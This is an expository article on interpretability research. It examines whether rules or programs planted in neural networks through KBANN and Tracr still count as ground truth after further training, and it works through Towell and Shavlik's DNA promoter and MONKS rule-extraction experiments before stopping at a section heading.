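# Whether a planted mechanism remains ground truth after further training of the network

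## Planted mechanisms and why further training puts them in doubt

An artificial neural network consists of simple computing units joined by links, each with a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its link, adds up the results and turns the sum into an output for the next units. In an ordinary network, a training program, not a person, sets the weights. It shows the network examples, measures the error of its answers and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. This is called gradient descent. Backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams set out in the 1980s in *Learning Internal Representations*, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, starting at the output and going back layer by layer. It also works for hidden units, which lie between input and output and whose role no one specifies in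 advance.

According to *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, all of a network's long-term knowledge lies in its connections and their weights. To a person, those weights are just long tables of numbers. Interpretability is research that tries to turn the numbers into something a person can follow, such as a set of if-then rules, a short program, or a circuit, which is the subset of a network's components that carries out a given computation. A procedure that does this is called an extraction method. Many extraction methods exist, but it is hard to find out whether any of them works.

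There is usually nothing to check an explanation extracted from a network against. If someone already had the correct account of how the network computes its output, nobody would need the extraction method. For this reason, according to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), no ground-truth explanation exists in general. When a method returns an unexpected explanation, the method may have failed or it may have exposed a fault in the network, and examining the explanation more closely will not show which. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the lack of accepted measures for such methods among the field's main problems.

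One way to get a known answer is to build it into the data. A researcher composes artificial images in which a chosen part should determine the label, trains a network on them, and expects a good method to point to that part. But the network may rely on something else. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) reports a check of one such dataset. A network trained on it reached high accuracy from the foreground alone, from the background alone and from both together, so the dataset's design did not establish what the network relied on. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes ground truth about the process that generated the data from ground truth about what influences the model's predictions, even if the model has learned the wrong relationship. Scoring an extraction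 method requires the second kind, so ground truth has to mean the correct account of how a particular network, with its particular weights, computes its output.

### Putting the answer into the weights

The more direct approach is to write a known computation, called a planted mechanism, into the network itself. Researchers introduced the two main techniques for doing this thirty years apart.

The older method, KBANN, dates from 1990 and turns a set of if-then rules into a network, then trains that network on examples. Its inventors tested it on rules about DNA. In *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1994) describe how each conclusion becomes a unit and each condition becomes a link into that unit. The link has weight ω if the condition must hold and −ω if it must not. The unit's threshold, or bias, is (P − ½)ω, where P is the number of conditions that must hold,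 so the incoming sum exceeds the bias only when every required condition is present and every forbidden one is absent. Towell and Shavlik found by experiment that ω = 4 works well. If several rules lead to the same conclusion, each gets its own unit, and any one of these can switch on a further unit with a bias of ω/2. At this stage the network classifies exactly as the rules do. KBANN then adds links of weight zero between neighbouring layers and changes all weights by tiny random amounts, so that training can learn what the rules left out. Training can therefore also use the added links to form a mechanism that nobody planted.

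The newer technique starts from a program and produces a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each position in it. Two kinds of layer take turns updating these lists. An attention layer moves information between positions. For each position, each of its attention heads computes how much weight to give the others and brings in a weighted average of their information. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, layer then works on each position separately. Both kinds of layer add their results to the lists, known as the residual stream, where later layers can read them. RASP is a small programming language with one kind of operation for each kind of layer. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) released Tracr, a compiler that translates RASP programs into transformer weights.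 Tracr makes a graph of the program's operations, determines which values each variable can take, builds an attention or MLP block for each operation from a library of hand-made parts, and stacks the blocks in a workable order. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream. For example, a program that computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x" becomes a transformer with 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one marks whether the current token is an "x", and one holds the answer. An MLP layer computes the mark, and a single attention head averages it to get the answer.

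*TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 RASP programs with their compiled weights for testing interpretability methods. Each program specifies the mechanism in its compiled network, so a method's findings can be checked against it.

### What training does to the answer key

This knowledge describes the network at the time of planting, but researchers often apply the extraction method after further training has changed the weights. In KBANN, the planted rules are only roughly right, and training is supposed to correct them. Researchers train compiled transformers further to make them more realistic. Lindner and colleagues regard success on an untouched compiled model as a minimum requirement for a method, because such models are much more orderly than anything training produces. Language models routinely go through fine-tuning, which trains an already trained network on narrower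 data to adapt it to a task. In each case, gradient descent changes the weights that carry the planted mechanism. It lowers the error, but it doesn't protect the mechanism unless someone adds a term to do so.

In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) stated that their method assumes "training does not significantly alter the meaning of units". They needed this assumption to label the extracted rules with names from the original ones. When they examined trained networks, they found signs that the meanings were usually quite stable, but they added that a 1986 paper by Sutton, *Two Problems With Backpropagation and Other Steepest-Descent Learning Procedures For Networks*, gave reason to doubt that this holds in general.

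Lindner and colleagues found the same problem in compiled transformers, under conditions that should have favoured the planted mechanism. They froze every weight of a compiled network and trained only one matrix, which compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They also penalised the compressed network for any departure from the original's layer-by-layer outputs. On a program that sorts numbers, the compressed network was almost perfectly accurate, but the similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed at around 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The discrepancy came from the variable for the position to which each number should move. The compiler had given every possible position its own dimension, while the compressed network seemed to store the position as a single number. They concluded that the compiler's annotations "no longer serve as the exact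 ground truth". If training one matrix is enough to change an encoding, there is good reason to doubt that a planted mechanism remains ground truth after training that can change every weight.

### Recovery and fidelity

People easily confuse recovery with fidelity. Recovery is the agreement between what a method extracts and what someone planted, while fidelity is the agreement between what it extracts and what the trained network does. Towell and Shavlik used "fidelity" in roughly this sense in 1993, for the ability of extracted rules to mimic the network they came from. A perfect method scores perfectly on both immediately after planting, but after further training it scores perfectly on recovery only if the mechanism is still there.

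Even in networks that nobody planted anything in, the two kinds of score can point in opposite directions. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, includes a test on GPT-2 small, an early language model. In the task, the model has to complete a sentence about two people with the right name. The accepted answer, for the purposes of the test, is a reference set of 15 attention heads taken from earlier research on how the model does this. One search algorithm found 60% of those heads, and its circuit scored 0.883 for faithfulness, a measure of how well the model still performs with everything outside the circuit switched off. Another found 67% of the heads and scored 0.217. So the algorithm that came closer to the accepted answer had the circuit that worked far less well. (The accepted answer in this case is itself a human reading of the model, and could be incomplete.)

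Fidelity is hard to measure because matching outputs are weak evidence that two mechanisms are the same. Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, compiled two RASP programs for the rule "the previous token is a and the current token is b". They agree at all 98 output positions in the 30 possible inputs but use different intermediate steps. Trained networks vary in the same way. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, to track whether the number of ones seen so far is odd or even. All 30 were always right, but the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer varied in size. It had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

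Scores based on interventions inside the network do better, but they usually replace the signals outside a proposed circuit, which also changes the circuit's own inputs. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which such a score ranked a candidate circuit above the known mechanism of a benchmark network, although the candidate reproduced substantially less of the network's behaviour. A high fidelity score is therefore evidence about the trained network, but it cannot simply replace the ground truth.

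### Five things that can happen

After further training, the planted mechanism may be *kept*, meaning that the same components still do the same computation, perhaps with slightly different weights. It is then still the ground truth. The mechanism may instead be *dropped*, meaning that the network no longer performs the computation at all.

The mechanism may also be *rerouted*, so that the same computation runs through other components. This happens in ordinary training. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits in language models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. Some attention heads that performed a function later performed it weakly or not at all, and other heads took it over, while the overall algorithm stayed the same. A method that reports the new heads has recovered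 the old mechanism only if the mechanism is defined by its algorithm rather than by its particular heads.

A *distributed* mechanism is one that training has spread over many components, each of which now does a part. Small shifts in this direction can happen without changing behaviour. He and colleagues observed a language model in which the number of heads needed to carry an answer went from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy held steady. Finally, a *supplemented* mechanism still runs, but training has added a second one, either a parallel route to the same answer or a small transformation on top that changes the output. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) contains cases of this last sort in compiled transformers, and others in which a different learning rate destroyed the compiled capability.

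These can occur together, and a low recovery score is not enough to distinguish them from each other or from a bad method applied to an intact mechanism. Distinguishing them requires tests on the network itself, such as removing components or swapping their activations between inputs.

### One unit, worked through

A single unit shows how a correct extraction can fail to recover a planted rule. KBANN translates the rule "A if B, C and D" into a unit with three links of weight 4 and a bias of (3 − ½) × 4 = 10. The unit's net input is the weighted sum of its inputs minus the bias, and its output is the logistic function of that net input, 1/(1 + e^(−net input)). This function is a smoothed step that equals 0.5 at zero, rises towards 1 above it and falls towards 0 below. The table shows net input and output for the planted unit and two variants.

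| Conditions true | Weights 4, bias 10 | Weights 4, bias 6 | Weights 20, bias 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | +2, output 0.88 | +6, output 0.998 | +10, output 0.99995 |
| Two | −2, output 0.12 | +2, output 0.88 | −10, output 0.00005 |
| One | −6, output 0.002 | −2, output 0.12 | −30, output near 0 |
| None | −10, output 0.00005 | −6, output 0.002 | −50, output near 0 |

Now suppose the training data contain many cases in which A holds although only two of the conditions do. In these cases the unit outputs 0.12 where it should output 1, so gradient descent lowers the bias. Suppose the bias ends at 6 and, for simplicity, the weights don't change. The rule changed when the bias fell below 8. Two true conditions now give +2, and the unit computes "A if at least 2 of B, C and D". This is an M-of-N rule, which holds when at least M of N listed conditions are true.

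An extractor that reports "2 of 3" agrees with the trained unit on all eight combinations of B, C and D, but with the planted rule on only five. An extractor that reports "B and C and D" recovers the planted rule exactly but is wrong about the trained unit on the other three combinations. Scoring by recovery of the planted rule therefore ranks the second extractor above the first, even though the first describes the trained unit correctly.

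Of the five outcomes, this one is "dropped", even though the unit and its links are still in place with exactly the planted weights. If training had instead left the bias at 10 and raised the weights to 6, the unit would also compute "2 of 3", since two true conditions would give +2 and one would give −4.

### The same rule, planted harder

Multiplying the original unit's weights and bias by 5 moves its outputs closer to 0 and 1. The unit still computes "B and C and D", but gradient descent now updates it very differently.

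With the ordinary squared error, the push on the bias is proportional to the error multiplied by the slope of the logistic function at the current net input. The slope equals the output times one minus the output, which is about 0.105 at a net input of 2 or −2 and about 0.00005 at 10 or −10. In the earlier case, where two conditions are true and A should hold, the planted unit with weights of 4 has an error of 0.88 and receives a push of about 0.09. The enlarged unit has an error of almost exactly 1, the maximum, but receives a push of about 0.00005, some two thousand times weaker. Gradient descent hardly moves a unit in this state, which is called saturated. The enlarged unit's bias must also fall further before the rule changes, from 50 to below 40 rather than from 10 to below 8.

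Towell and Shavlik met this problem in practice. KBANN networks start out giving confident answers, right or wrong, and standard backpropagation changes the weights little when an answer is confident. They switched to cross-entropy error, which cancels the slope of the activation function at the output units, so a confidently wrong output produces a large weight change. The slope still affects the updates to hidden units, so a rule planted deep inside a network can still be hard to change. They also described an optional penalty for moving weights away from their planted values, which would make trained networks easier to interpret, but none of the experiments in their 1994 article used it.

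A mechanism can survive training because it suits the data or because gradient descent could not shift it, and the intact rule looks the same in both cases. Two researchers could plant the same rule, train on the same examples for the same time with squared error, and reach opposite conclusions about whether planted rules last, only because one chose weights of 4 and the other chose weights of 20.

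## DNA rules refined by backpropagation

In 1993, Towell and Shavlik used KBANN to plant biologists' rules in a network, trained the network on real data, and extracted rules from the result. In their main test, the network classified stretches of DNA by whether they contained a promoter, a short sequence just before a gene where the protein RNA polymerase binds.

Training certainly changed the mechanism in this case. The planted rules recognised none of the promoters in the data, while the trained networks recognised most of them, so the planted rules cannot correctly describe how the trained networks worked. It is less clear which parts of the rules survived, and how reliably the extracted rules show this.

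### The planted rules

DNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide, which biologists write as A, G, T and C. Each example was a sequence of 57 nucleotides, 50 before the point where the cell starts to copy the gene and seven after it. Positions before that point have negative numbers. The 53 promoters came from a published compilation, and Towell and Shavlik cut the 53 non-promoters at random from a piece of viral DNA that does not bind RNA polymerase. The network had four input units for each position, one per nucleotide, for a total of 228.

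The rules came from the biological literature and form a small hierarchy. In the table, a hyphen stands for any nucleotide.

| Conclusion | Planted conditions |
|---|---|
| Promoter | Contact and conformation |
| Contact | Minus-35 and minus-10 |
| Minus-35 | Any one of CTTGAC, TTGACA, TTG-CA or TTGAC, each at a fixed position |
| Minus-10 | Any one of TATAAT (at either of two positions), TA-A-T or TA---T |
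| Conformation | Any one of four patterns, with 3, 8, 8 and 17 required nucleotides |

The protein has to bind at two regions, minus-35 and minus-10, which are named after their distance from the starting point. The conformation rules were an attempt to capture the twist of the DNA helix, which has to align the two binding sites.

The rules failed because they were too strict. They require the most probable nucleotide at each position, but no position has the same nucleotide in every promoter. Three of the nucleotides in the minus-10 patterns each occur in about 85% of promoters. If they occurred independently, only about 61% of promoters would have all three, and every further condition lowers that share. The rules therefore rejected all 106 examples and scored 50%, since half of the examples were not promoters.

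### The planted network

Under the formulas in Towell and Shavlik's 1994 article, the unit for CTTGAC has six links of weight ω = 4 and a bias of (6 − ½) × 4 = 22. A perfect match gives a net input of 2, and one wrong nucleotide gives −2. The unit above it, for minus-35 as a whole, has a link of weight 4 from each of the four patterns and a bias of ω/2 = 2, so one active pattern is enough to activate it. The promoter unit has links of weight 4 from contact and conformation and a bias of 1.5 × 4 = 6. If contact is fully on and conformation fully off, its net input is 4 − 6 = −2, and the network classifies the sequence as a non-promoter.

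These are the heavy links. KBANN also adds near-zero links, so that each of the twelve pattern units is linked to all 228 inputs. That makes 2,736 links, out of about 3,000 in the whole network. Only 77 of the 2,736 start out heavy, and 36 of those belong to the conformation patterns.

KBANN can also plant an M-of-N rule. The 1994 article shows a unit for "2 of 4" with four links of weight ω and a bias of 3ω/2. Calculated the same way, a "3 of 6" unit has a bias of 10, while the CTTGAC unit, which requires all six bases, has a bias of 22. Training can therefore loosen the CTTGAC rule by lowering only the bias.

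Towell and Shavlik trained each network on nine tenths of the examples (about 95) and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every example had been tested ten times. Training stopped when every output was within 0.2 of the right answer, after five passes without improvement, or after 500 passes. After each example, the program also multiplied the weights by 0.99999. This weight decay slowly shrinks any weight that the training examples do not maintain.

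### Two ways to read the network

Towell and Shavlik compared two extraction methods. Both treat each unit as either on or off and look for the combinations of inputs that turn it on.

SUBSET, Towell and Shavlik's version of the best published method at the time, does this by searching for sets of positive links whose weights add up to more than the unit's bias, and then for sets of negative links that would cancel each positive set. Each positive set becomes a rule, with exceptions where the negative links require them. The number of possible sets doubles with every additional link, so a complete search is infeasible for real networks. They capped the search at a level that gave about 300 rules per network.

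They had noticed that many of SUBSET's rules were variants of one another. If any three of four conditions turn a unit on, SUBSET needs four separate rules to express it. Their own method, MofN, looks for such groups directly, in six steps:

1. It sorts the links into each unit into groups of similar weight, merging groups until no two are closer than 0.25.
2. It gives every link in a group the group's average weight.
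3. It removes groups that do not matter. Some can never make a difference, whatever the other inputs are. For the rest, the program runs the training examples and sets the input from each group to zero in turn. If this never switches the unit on or off, the group goes.
4. It freezes the remaining weights and retrains the biases by backpropagation, with a steeper activation function that makes the units behave more like switches.
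5. It writes each unit out as a rule with weighted conditions and a threshold.
6. It simplifies these into plain M-of-N rules where it can.

One of their examples is a unit with seven links and a bias of 10.9. Three links have weights around 6.1 and four have weights around 1.1, so steps 1 and 2 produce two groups. Two heavy links add up to 12.2, which exceeds the bias and turns the unit on, but one heavy link and all four light ones add up to only 10.5. Step 3 therefore removes the light links, since they never change whether the unit turns on. This leaves a "2 of 3" rule, under which the unit turns on when at least two of the three heavy links are active.

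### What training did to the rules

To get rule sets that a person could inspect, Towell and Shavlik trained a network on all 106 promoter examples and applied both methods to it. In MofN's version, a promoter needs minus-35 and minus-10, and the conformation rules have disappeared. Nearly half of the heavy links that KBANN had planted between the inputs and the pattern units had thus lost their purpose. ("Contact" is missing too, but this is probably just tidying up. Once conformation is gone, promoter and contact have the same conditions, and KBANN adds no direct link that would let training skip the contact unit.)

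Training left the minus-35 pattern TTG-CA unchanged, but it turned CTTGAC into a rule that holds if any three of five nucleotides match. The first T is no longer among the five. In random DNA with equal shares of the four nucleotides, the planted CTTGAC would occur at its position once in 4,096 sequences, and the new rule would hold in about one in ten.

Another minus-35 rule kept its weights because MofN could not reduce it to a simple count. The rule adds 4.0 for each nucleotide that matches TTGAT, adds 1.5 for each of three alternatives, subtracts 1.5 for each of several others, and holds if the total exceeds 10. Training had also changed which nucleotide mattered most at the position of the final T. All four planted patterns required a C there, but this rule adds only 1.5 for a C and 4.0 for a T.

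These results vary between networks. Towell and Shavlik's *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (1991) printed the rules from an earlier promoter network. The conformation rules were gone there too, but the counterpart of TTG-CA had loosened slightly and accepted A or T in place of the G.

SUBSET extracts rather different rules from the 1993 network. In MofN's rules, any one of the four minus-35 patterns suffices, as in the planted rules. In SUBSET's, three of the patterns no longer suffice on their own, and two of the three have to hold together, though a few other combinations of nucleotides are still enough by themselves. But SUBSET's patterns are looser, so the two rule sets may often give the same answer even though they describe different mechanisms. MofN retrained the biases before it wrote its rules and SUBSET did not, which may explain part of the difference. SUBSET's printed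 rules are not a good standard either, because Towell and Shavlik limited the search so severely to keep the list short that the rules misclassified about a quarter of the training examples.

Both methods indicate that M-of-N conditions had replaced exact matching. SUBSET does not write rules in M-of-N form, yet its minus-10 rules together amount to roughly "3 of 7", so the pattern probably did not come only from MofN's bias toward such rules.

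### Did the network really drop conformation?

SUBSET provides good evidence that training changed the planted promoter rule. The method lists a set of links as a rule only if their weights alone exceed the bias. In the planted promoter unit, contact contributed 4 against a bias of 6, so conformation was necessary. SUBSET's promoter rule also needs only minus-35 and minus-10, so the weights or the bias must have changed enough to make conformation unnecessary. Because SUBSET uses the biases as training left them, the retraining in MofN's fourth step cannot explain this result.

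MofN adds a kind of ablation test. Its third step switches off groups of links and checks whether the unit changes state. The promoter unit's links from contact and conformation both started with a weight of 4, and MofN would have grouped them together if their weights had stayed close. It removed only the conformation link, so the two links were in separate groups and training must have driven their weights apart.

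Towell and Shavlik also compared their result with programs that don't use neural networks. Mooney and Shavlik recall in a later review that many methods for revising hand-written rules to fit data appeared in the 1990s. One of them, EITHER, edits the rules using the examples they get wrong. It also dropped the conformation rules. Another program, LINUS, builds a decision tree from the 228 inputs and 16 more that indicate whether each conclusion in the planted rules holds. It could have used conformation but seldom did. Towell and Shavlik concluded that nucleotides outside the two binding regions matter less than the conformation hypothesis suggests.

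This supports the extraction only indirectly. The results from EITHER and LINUS show that the examples can be classified without conformation, but not that this network classified them that way. All the programs also worked from the same 106 examples and the same rules, and the planted conformation patterns were rarely satisfied. The shortest needs three particular nucleotides, which a random sequence has with a probability of 1 in 64, and the others need eight or more. To recognise promoters, any program had to stop requiring these patterns, whether or not the twist of the helix matters. The results do not rule out that a looser version of the conformation rules would have been useful.

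A rule can also be dropped while the units that compute it remain. SUBSET and MofN both test whether conformation was *needed* for the promoter unit to turn on, but a unit that isn't needed can still push the output up or down a little. The pattern units for conformation may also have kept detecting the same nucleotides as before, with nothing above them depending on the result. The printed rules contain no entry for conformation itself, so they don't show whether this happened. A researcher who searched the hidden units for the planted patterns might have found them intact and wrongly concluded that the network still used them.

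### How closely the rules match the network

Towell and Shavlik measured fidelity on two tasks, promoters and splice junctions, by comparing the extracted rules' outputs with the network's on the training examples. Splice junctions are the points in a gene where the cell cuts out superfluous DNA before it makes a protein. The network takes 60 nucleotides and classifies the middle as the beginning of such a section, the end of one, or neither. Towell and Shavlik used 1,000 splice-junction examples. The planted rules classified 61% correctly, mostly by labelling examples "neither". They recognised 40% of one kind of junction and 3% of the other.

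| Task and method | Agreement on all training examples | Where the network was right | Where the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters, MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Promoters, SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Splice junctions, MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Splice junctions, SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |

(The top row cannot be exactly right, since an overall rate cannot be higher than both of its parts. Rounding or averaging over many networks may be the reason.)

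The 99% fidelity is weak evidence about the mechanism. Promoter networks learned almost all of their training examples, so any rules that get those examples right will agree with the network on nearly all of them, wherever the rules came from. EITHER, for example, produced rules that were perfect on the training set without using a network. Those rules would have agreed with the network on every example the network got right, a slightly higher rate of agreement than MofN's.

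The examples that the network got wrong are more informative, because a faithful copy should make the same mistakes. MofN's promoter rules repeated only 10% of them. The task has only two possible answers, so the rules were right on the other 90%. The rules were not entirely independent of the network, since they erred on only 2% of the examples that it got right. These figures come from few cases, but they suggest that the extraction corrected the network as well as describing it.

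MofN's fourth step is a likely cause. It retrains the biases to bring down the error rate, which the first three steps can raise. If this training uses the correct labels, as the description suggests, it pulls the rules towards the right answers even where the network is wrong. SUBSET has no such step, and it reproduced more of the network's mistakes on both tasks, although it was the poorer copy overall.

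Towell and Shavlik wanted better rules about DNA, and for that purpose they were right to count the corrections as an advantage. MofN's promoter rules were significantly more accurate on unseen examples than those of any other method they tested, and its splice-junction rules were slightly more accurate than the networks they came from. Towell and Shavlik suggested that the networks had overfitted, picking up accidental regularities in the training examples, many of them through links with low weights, and that the extraction removed these. But those links were part of how the network computed its output, so rules that leave them out can describe the biology more accurately and still be less faithful to the network.

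### Did the units keep their meaning?

MofN reuses the planted names, so if the minus-35 unit had come to detect something else, the method would print the new conditions under the old label.

Towell and Shavlik assumed, with varying confidence, that training does not change the meanings of a network's units. In 1991, they wrote that examination of trained networks "validates" the assumption. Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, reported that observation suggests the assumption is valid. By 1993, Towell and Shavlik were more cautious and cited Sutton's doubts. None of the three articles gives the number of units inspected or a criterion for when a meaning has changed.

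Whether the units kept their meaning depends on how specifically "meaning" is defined. If "minus-35" means "evidence of binding around position −35", the promoter network supports the claim of stability, and the names are useful labels. The extracted minus-35 rules refer only to positions in the planted region, even though training could have strengthened each pattern unit's links to other positions. For ground truth, the stricter definition matters, in which "minus-35" means the planted patterns themselves. Most of the units no longer matched those patterns after training, and one had changed so much that it favored a different nucleotide.

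Some of the stability came from the design. KBANN's added links run only between neighbouring levels, so training cannot easily bypass an intermediate conclusion. The 1994 article by Towell and Shavlik describes a contrasting system by Katz, which builds new connections past the intermediate steps to classify faster and soon loses its resemblance to the planted knowledge. In the splice-junction network, Towell and Shavlik also froze some units that merely define terms, so those units were certain to keep their meaning whatever the data contained.

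Shavlik (1994) later wrote, in *Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning*, that anyone who reuses the names for extracted rules needs to ensure that training does not alter the link between a unit and its symbol. He worried in particular about distributed representations, in which a concept has shifted from one unit to a pattern across several.

### Units that nobody planted

In the splice-junction task, training supplemented the planted rules. Earlier experiments had indicated that these rules lacked some concepts the task requires. Towell and colleagues therefore added hidden units with no assigned role, each connected to a window of 20 nucleotides and to one output. The weights on these connections started near zero. Both the networks and the extracted rules made fewer errors with these units.

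The new units learned features that partly repeat the planted rules. One unit responded to C, A and G at positions −3 to −1. The planted rule for the same kind of junction requires "A or C", then A, then G at these positions, and six more nucleotides after them. The trained network thus had a second source of evidence for part of that rule. None of the new features was enough to identify a junction by itself, but they added support to the planted conclusions.

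These features were also fairly reproducible. Four typical rules from one training run had 20 conditions in total, and 14 of these turned up in at least six of the nine other runs, which used largely the same examples. The planted rules contain none of these features, so a recovery score would count them as errors.

The added units were harder to interpret than the planted ones. After training, the planted units were still almost always close to fully on or fully off, as the extraction method requires. The added units sometimes were not, and in those cases Towell and colleagues changed the network to suit the method, making these units' activation functions steeper during training until they behaved like switches.

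### What weight decay could have done

A planted rule might also disappear because of weight decay rather than the data. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little after each example, and a weight that training does not restore will keep shrinking. Towell and Shavlik did not calculate how much of a planted rule this could remove, but their settings make it easy to do so.

A promoter network trained on about 95 examples for at most 500 passes gets at most about 47,500 updates. Since 0.99999 to the power of 47,500 is about 0.62, an unused link that started at 4 would still have a weight of about 2.5 at the end. That is far above the added links, which began near zero, so decay alone does not erase a planted rule in these networks. Most of the networks probably stopped training much earlier. In the 1994 experiments, which used similar stopping rules, promoter networks generally stopped because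 they had learned their training examples perfectly. After 20 passes, an unused link would keep 98% of its weight.

Whether the unit would still apply its rule after the full 500 passes depends on whether its bias shrinks along with its weights. The shortest conformation pattern has three links of weight 4 and a bias of 10. If the weights and bias all shrink to 62% of their original values, a full match gives a net input of about 1.2 instead of 2, and the unit still applies the rule, but less sharply. If the bias stays at 10, the three links add up to only about 7.5, and the unit no longer turns on. The published formula covers only the link weights. In either case, a person who inspected the weights could still recognise the pattern.

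In the splice-junction networks, by contrast, an unused rule could decay away. With 1,000 examples, each network trained on about 900, so 500 passes would make 450,000 updates. An unused weight would shrink to about 1% of its original value, so a link of weight 4 would end up at about 0.04 and look like one of the added links. Few networks may have trained for that long, but in 1994 the splice-junction networks, unlike the promoter networks, often failed to learn their examples well enough to stop early. If a planted rule is missing from such a network, it may have decayed because it was unused, even if the data never contradicted it.

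Shavlik recommended that weights in knowledge-based networks decay towards their planted values instead of towards zero. This would preserve more of the original rules, but a rule that is not needed to fit the data would also stay in the network indefinitely.

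## Wrong and incomplete rules planted on purpose

In the DNA study, nobody knew the correct rules for recognising promoters, so nobody could check whether training had corrected the planted rules. In the same 1993 article, Towell and Shavlik report experiments on artificial tasks whose correct rules they knew. They damaged these rules in specific ways, planted them, trained the network on correctly labelled examples, and examined the rules that MofN and SUBSET extracted.

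### The MONKS problems

The two tasks are known as the MONKS problems, and Thrun and colleagues had used them in 1991 to compare 25 learning programs. Each example describes a figure by the shape of its head and body (round, square or octagonal), whether it smiles, what it holds (a sword, a balloon or a flag), the colour of its jacket (one of four), and whether it wears a tie. Only 432 figures are possible, so a researcher can test a network on all of them.

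In the first problem, a figure counts as a monk if its head and body have the same shape or its jacket is red. This takes four rules, one for each shape and one for the jacket. In the second, a figure is a monk if exactly two of six conditions hold: round head, round body, smile, sword, red jacket and tie. Expressing this takes 15 ordinary if-then rules of six conditions each, but two M-of-N conditions are enough, one requiring that at least two of the six hold and the other ruling out three or more. The second problem is much harder to learn. Nine of the 23 programs that attempted the first problem classified every figure correctly, compared with four of 25 on the second.

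Towell and Shavlik damaged both rule sets by deleting conditions, adding unnecessary ones, and replacing necessary conditions with unnecessary ones. They changed every rule each time. In the first set they also negated conditions, so the network had to learn the opposite of what they had planted. In the second they also changed the count, planting "exactly N" with N set to 1, 3, 4 or 5, or "N or more" with N from 1 to 5. In total there were five damaged versions of the first set and 15 of the second.

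Small changes of this kind can have large effects. For example, if the three shape rules in the first problem lost their conditions on the body, all 432 figures would count as monks instead of the correct 216, because every head has one of the three shapes.

For each damaged version, Towell and Shavlik trained a copy of the planted network on a small share of the figures until it classified them all correctly. They then applied both extraction methods and tested the network and the two sets of extracted rules on all 432 figures. If any of the three misclassified any figure, they started again with a fresh copy and a slightly larger training set that included all the earlier examples. They stopped when all three were perfect or the training set contained every figure. They repeated this procedure 25 times and averaged the results.

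### Correct extraction without recovery

On the first problem, MofN extracted the correct rules in four of the five versions, and in the fifth its rules contained several useless conditions. On the second problem, it extracted the correct rules in every version that it learned. SUBSET was less reliable. In one version of the first problem, it never found rules that classified every figure correctly, although the network reliably learned the task from half of the figures.

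Every rule set that Towell and Shavlik planted was wrong, so none of MofN's correct rule sets matches a planted one. A researcher who scored MofN by how well it recovered the planted rules would therefore count its best results as failures. In the DNA study, that researcher could still have argued that MofN had misread the network, because nobody could say what the refined rules should have been. In the MONKS experiments, Towell and Shavlik knew in advance what the correct rules after training should be, and that these differed from the planted ones.

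But they knew only the rule of the task, and had to infer how the network computed its answers. A network that classifies all 432 figures of the second problem correctly could count the true conditions and check the count against two limits, or it could have separate units that recognise particular pairs. Testing it on every figure can't show which mechanism it uses. The planted structure makes the first more likely, and MofN's rules agree with it, but MofN searches for exactly this kind of rule.

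As in the DNA study, the extracted rules could be correct for the task without matching the network. In all but one of the plotted versions, MofN needed fewer training examples than the network to get every figure right. With training sets between those two sizes, the extracted rules made no mistakes, but the network they came from still did. Towell and Shavlik again attributed this to the low-weight links that MofN removes. They could have measured fidelity on all 432 possible inputs, but they report only the sizes of the training sets and rule sets.

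### Networks that could not learn the task

In seven of the 15 damaged versions of the second problem, the network could not learn even its training examples. It failed when a single necessary condition had been swapped for an unnecessary one, when the planted rule required exactly four or exactly five conditions, and when the rule was of the "N or more" kind. Towell and Shavlik found this moderately surprising, because none of the damage was severe. They had hoped that a network with useless rules would behave like an ordinary one with random starting weights, which needed 47% of the figures to learn this problem. Instead, they wrote, it fell into a local minimum, where any small change to the weights increases the error.

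They did not explain why "exactly three" could be corrected to "exactly two" while "exactly four" could not. KBANN's formulas suggest a reason. An "exactly N" rule needs one unit that turns on when at least N conditions hold and another that turns on when more than N do. With the usual weight of 4, the first unit's bias is (N − ½) × 4, which is 6 for the correct rule. The table shows how the planted unit responds to a figure that meets two conditions and so should count as a monk. The last column gives the slope of the logistic function, because a hidden unit's update is proportional to that slope.

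| Planted rule | Bias of the first unit | Net input with two true conditions | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 | 10 | −2 | 0.105 |
| Exactly 4 | 14 | −6 | 0.0025 |
| Exactly 5 | 18 | −10 | 0.00005 |

Such a figure produces an update about 40 times weaker for "exactly 4" than for "exactly 3", and the bias for "exactly 4" has to fall twice as far. If this is what happened, the planted units were too saturated to change.

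The "N or more" rules have a different problem. If KBANN turned each of them into a single unit, as its formula for M-of-N rules does, then no weights could have produced the right answers. The average net input to a single unit either rises or falls steadily with the number of true conditions, so the unit cannot be off with one true condition, on with two and off again with three. The network would have needed a second unit to apply the upper limit. (The failures that Towell and Shavlik describe add up to at least eight, not seven, so one of these networks may have learned the task after all. It would then have had more than one unit to work with.)

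MofN and SUBSET rarely extracted the correct rules from networks that had failed to learn. This is not a fault in either method, because these networks did not compute the correct rules. It is harder to say what they did compute, because training had changed their weights. Neither the planted rules nor the correct ones can therefore serve as ground truth for these networks.

### Missing vocabulary

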